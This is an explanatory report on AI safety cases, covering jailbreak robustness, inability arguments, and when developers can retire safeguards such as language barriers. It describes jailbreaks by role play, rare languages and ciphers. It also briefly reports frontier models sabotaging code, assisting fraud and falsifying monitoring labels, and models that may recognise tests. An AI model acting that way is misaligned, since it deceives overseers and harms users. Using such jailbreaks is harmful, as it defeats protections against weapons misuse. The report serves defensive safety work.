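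A model with a high unsafe rate on plain requests also has more room to improve under attack. Sexual content started with the highest average unsafe rate of the eleven categories and was the only one in which that rate fell under attack, from 20.3% to 17.7%. The three models may still be robust, but the benchmark doesn't establish that they are.

### Does a model that understands a rule follow it?

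The main objection to relying on understanding is that a model may know something is forbidden and do it anyway. In the formula, n could approach 1 while w stays low. The small open models in *Unpredictable Safety*, for example, often gave harmful guidance about surveillance after correctly identifying the harm.

The leaderboard seems to show the same thing in much stronger models. Timm and colleagues asked each of the four main models to classify the 360 requests as harmful or harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all of them harmful, and Grok 4.5 all but one. The researchers counted blocked or refused attempts as "harmful", and providers often blocked plain biology requests to both models and plain chemistry requests to Grok, but rarely blocked the others. Both models also refused nearly all the requests without a jailbreak. But the right combination of jailbreak techniques still got harmful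 answers to at least 75% of the requests in a subject.

At that success rate, nw can't be above 0.25. If the models still recognised the harm, then w fell from nearly 1 to 0.25 or less, and the objection is correct. But the models had labelled the requests in plain form, not as the jailbreaks presented them. A jailbreak that presents a request as part of a story or a technical manual may persuade the model that the request is harmless, in which case n fell instead. Timm and colleagues interpret their results as a failure to keep refusing, but the labels alone don't show whether n or w fell.

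Tests of models acting on their own also support the objection. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI systems and coaching whistleblowers. These case studies don't show how common such behaviour is, but they do show that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic still treats agentic misalignment as an active problem.

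But understanding does affect what models do, and the objection is too strong if it denies this. In Zaremba's tests, the same model with the same training followed clear rules more reliably when it had longer to think. The Claude results suggest that training on reasons can change behaviour in situations the training didn't include. Both results depend on earlier training that had given the model some tendency to follow rules, which better understanding could then extend to new cases.

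Developers could check a frontier model's activations during a successful jailbreak for the signs of harm that Aziz and colleagues found. If those signs stay strong while the model answers a harmful request in a role play, its developer needs to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. If they fade, the model has misjudged the request, and more reasoning, or training on similarly disguised requests, is more likely to help.

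## When can a developer rely on what a model cannot do?

Before releasing a model, a developer must decide which protections to count on. Several safety-critical industries make such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases*. A developer might argue, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period is below 0.1%.

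"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. By analogy, a diamond could be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant who can't walk (*inability*), is in jail (*control*) or doesn't steal (*trustworthiness*), or we could believe it is safe because a credible head of security says so (*deference*). An *inability argument* is that a model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

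### What an inability argument has to show

Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in steps:

1. A team of testers lists the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if the model had no restrictions.
2. The testers design safe *proxy tasks*, such as questions about weapons development, that a model would have to manage before it could do the real thing.
3. They fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of these tasks and show that it still fails.
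4. They argue that the model won't gain the ability while it is in use, and that attackers won't find much better methods than the testers did.

The last step is hard because testers always miss some methods and new software tools can make an old model more capable. Developers therefore need a *margin of safety*, which they can show if the model also fails easier versions of the tasks.

A claim that one safeguard confuses a model is much narrower. Attackers can choose how to phrase a request, so what matters is the form that works best for them. With the earlier formula for harmful answers, this is

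h_max = the largest value of cᵢ(1 − rᵢ) over all forms i

An inability argument claims that every cᵢ is close to zero, even after fine-tuning. A language barrier makes only one cᵢ small, because a model that can't understand a harmful request in Zulu may still know the answer. Suppose a model can answer 2% of harmful requests in a rare language and 95% of those in English role play, and it refuses 80% of the role-play requests it can answer. Then h_max is at least 19% (95% × 20%), however badly the model reads the rare language.

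Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning as a form of control rather than inability. This fits the evidence that a little retraining often brings the knowledge back. Filtering the training data comes closer to making a model truly unable to do something, but only when the people trying to misuse it can't retrain it or can't get the missing data.

Even a sound inability argument would fail if the model understood everything. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as practical and potentially very strong, but expect them to scale badly, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar prediction and points out that the arguments that would replace inability don't yet have well-established methods, though developers will come to depend on them just as the stakes rise.

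### How one inability argument expired

Until May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude models under baseline protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed this only while a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Relying on the baseline protections therefore depended on an inability argument with a margin of safety.

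Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company stopped relying on what its models could not do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still far enough below the threshold for stronger protections, known as ASL-3, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic decided to prepare the ASL-3 protections for its next flagship model before it knew whether the model would need them, partly so that it could start finding their flaws. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them.

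Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was over the threshold when it released the model. It was still investigating, and said it might return to the baseline protections. An inability argument fails when the developer can no longer support it, which may happen well before anyone demonstrates the dangerous ability. Claude Sonnet 4 did not come near the threshold in the same evaluations, so the argument still held for that model.

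The new protections included classifiers that check prompts and replies, a bug bounty, and tighter security for the model's weights. The new case still relied partly on the model's limits, because Anthropic reasoned that jailbreaks that greatly reduce a model's capabilities are unlikely to help an attacker. That was reasonable in 2025, but the company's researchers have since advised developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers.

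Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests also couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Inability arguments in late 2026

Developers still argue that their models can't help with certain harms, but they make this argument for fewer harms and with less confidence than before. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It argued only that the model couldn't supply the rare expertise needed for novel ones, and said this judgment was "much less clear" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic reached the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

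Within weeks, OpenAI could no longer make a similar argument about cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical capabilities. By 1 September it had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

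A company can also give up an inability argument because of a forecast. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which the company judged, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met this threshold. In a system card from the day before, Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner notes that both can be true. The company's policy at the start of the year also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out this lower threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

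The frameworks now treat inability as a starting point. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a developer's case that its models won't commit serious sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk gets harder to rule out, the case will probably need restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the models tend to behave. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still begins its sabotage argument by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its stated limitations include the possibilities that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

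OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work toward, because models' new abilities make them harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

### A procedure for retiring a safeguard

A developer that relies on a model's ignorance needs to notice when that ignorance ends. It should start by measuring comprehension and refusal separately, since a model may give few harmful answers either because it doesn't understand the requests or because it refuses them. The developer can measure comprehension with harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same language or format, and refusal with harmful requests that the model can understand.

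The developer should run the comprehension test on the strongest model available, including unreleased ones, because that model best indicates what the next product will be able to read. Axios reports that Anthropic staff heavily use a model the company has no plans to release. The developer should also test a version without refusal training. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a refusal for inability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, declined to decode harmful sentences in a cipher it could read almost perfectly.

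Attackers will give the model tools, examples and perhaps further training, so the tests have to include them. Developers can easily test too little. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. How much fine-tuning the tests should cover depends on who can fine-tune the model. If anyone can download it, the developer has to assume that someone will fine-tune it.

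The developer should then write down, before testing, which result would end its reliance on the safeguard. Comprehension usually improves gradually, so there may be no obvious point at which to stop relying on it, and a company with a launch date to meet may be reluctant to act on a bad result. Clymer and colleagues similarly want auditors to keep checking a safety case and to revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it.

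It is hard to decide in advance which test result should count as the threshold for a broad capability. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold is difficult to define in practice. In 2024 it stopped committing to tests specified in advance because its most accurate tests kept changing. Setting a threshold for a single safeguard is much easier, because a developer can define and measure a specific ability, such as how well a model answers questions in Somali.

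Finally, the replacement has to be ready before the old safeguard fails, or the developer must choose between delaying the model and releasing it unprotected. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The current policy doesn't promise this unconditionally, because if one company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead. But in November, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

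A replacement safeguard also costs money and needs testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. To test its biological weapons classifiers, Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system.

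### An example with three models

Suppose a company's chat model reads one rare language badly and has had no refusal training in it. The company wants the model to answer fewer than 5% of harmful requests in that language. The share it answers is h = c(1 − r), where c is the share it is able to answer and r is the fraction of those it refuses. Since h can never exceed c, the company can meet its target without any refusals while c is below 5%. It decides to stop relying on the language barrier once c reaches 2%, to leave time to build a replacement. The numbers in the table are made up.

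| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c in an ordinary test | 0.4% | 1% | 45% |
| c without refusal training, with tools and fine-tuning | 1% | 3% | 60% |
| h if the model refuses 30% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 42% |
| Refusal rate needed to keep h below 5% | None | None | 92% |
| h if the model refuses 95% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 3% |

(The last three rows use the higher values of c.)

Model 2 passes the ordinary test, but its score in the harder test is over the 2% limit, so the company starts refusal training in the language while the barrier still works. If the training raises the refusal rate to 95%, Model 3 gives harmful answers to 3% of the requests instead of 42%. A company that measured only h would have seen 0.7% and then 2.1%, both well within its target, and would have had no other safeguard ready for Model 3.

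The test also needs enough questions. If a model gets none of 50 questions right, its true c could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). To show that c is below 2%, the company needs about 150 questions if the model gets none right, or about 850 if it gets ten right. The questions should require written answers, because a model could get far more than 2% of multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

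The procedure works here only because Model 2 happened to fall between 2% and 5%. If c had jumped from 1% to 60%, the warning would have come at the same time as the failure. The company can partly protect itself against this by testing a model before releasing it, since it can then delay the release while it trains the refusals.

### Should developers keep weak layers?

A safeguard that a developer no longer relies on may still be worth keeping. Suppose it has an independent 70% chance of stopping each attempt. Someone who tries once succeeds 30% of the time, while someone who tries ten times succeeds at least once 97% of the time. The safeguard does little against a determined attacker but stops most people who try only once.

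Weak layers can also slow down long projects. The experts Anthropic consulted for ASL-3 thought most of the danger from weapons assistance came from long processes that require repeated interactions with a model. If an attacker needs 20 useful answers and each has a 90% chance of getting through, all 20 get through on the first try only 12% of the time. But the attacker can retry, and a universal jailbreak might get past the layer at every step. This helps explain why Anthropic concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

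The strongest reason to remove a weak layer is that it can hide whether the other protections work. If a model produces gibberish in Somali, for example, its developer may not notice that it has hardly learned to refuse in that language. Strong layers can also create false confidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A developer can catch both problems by testing each layer with the others switched off and checking that each one is running wherever it should be.

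Safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

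Anthropic could make that adjustment because a classifier has settings, and Anthropic can also exempt people it has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted version of the same model. A developer can't make such exemptions when the safeguard is a model's poor Somali, which hinders doctors as well as poisoners.

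A weak safeguard that does little harm to ordinary users, such as a training data filter, is worth keeping if the safety case would still hold without it. Leaving a model bad at a language is much harder to justify.
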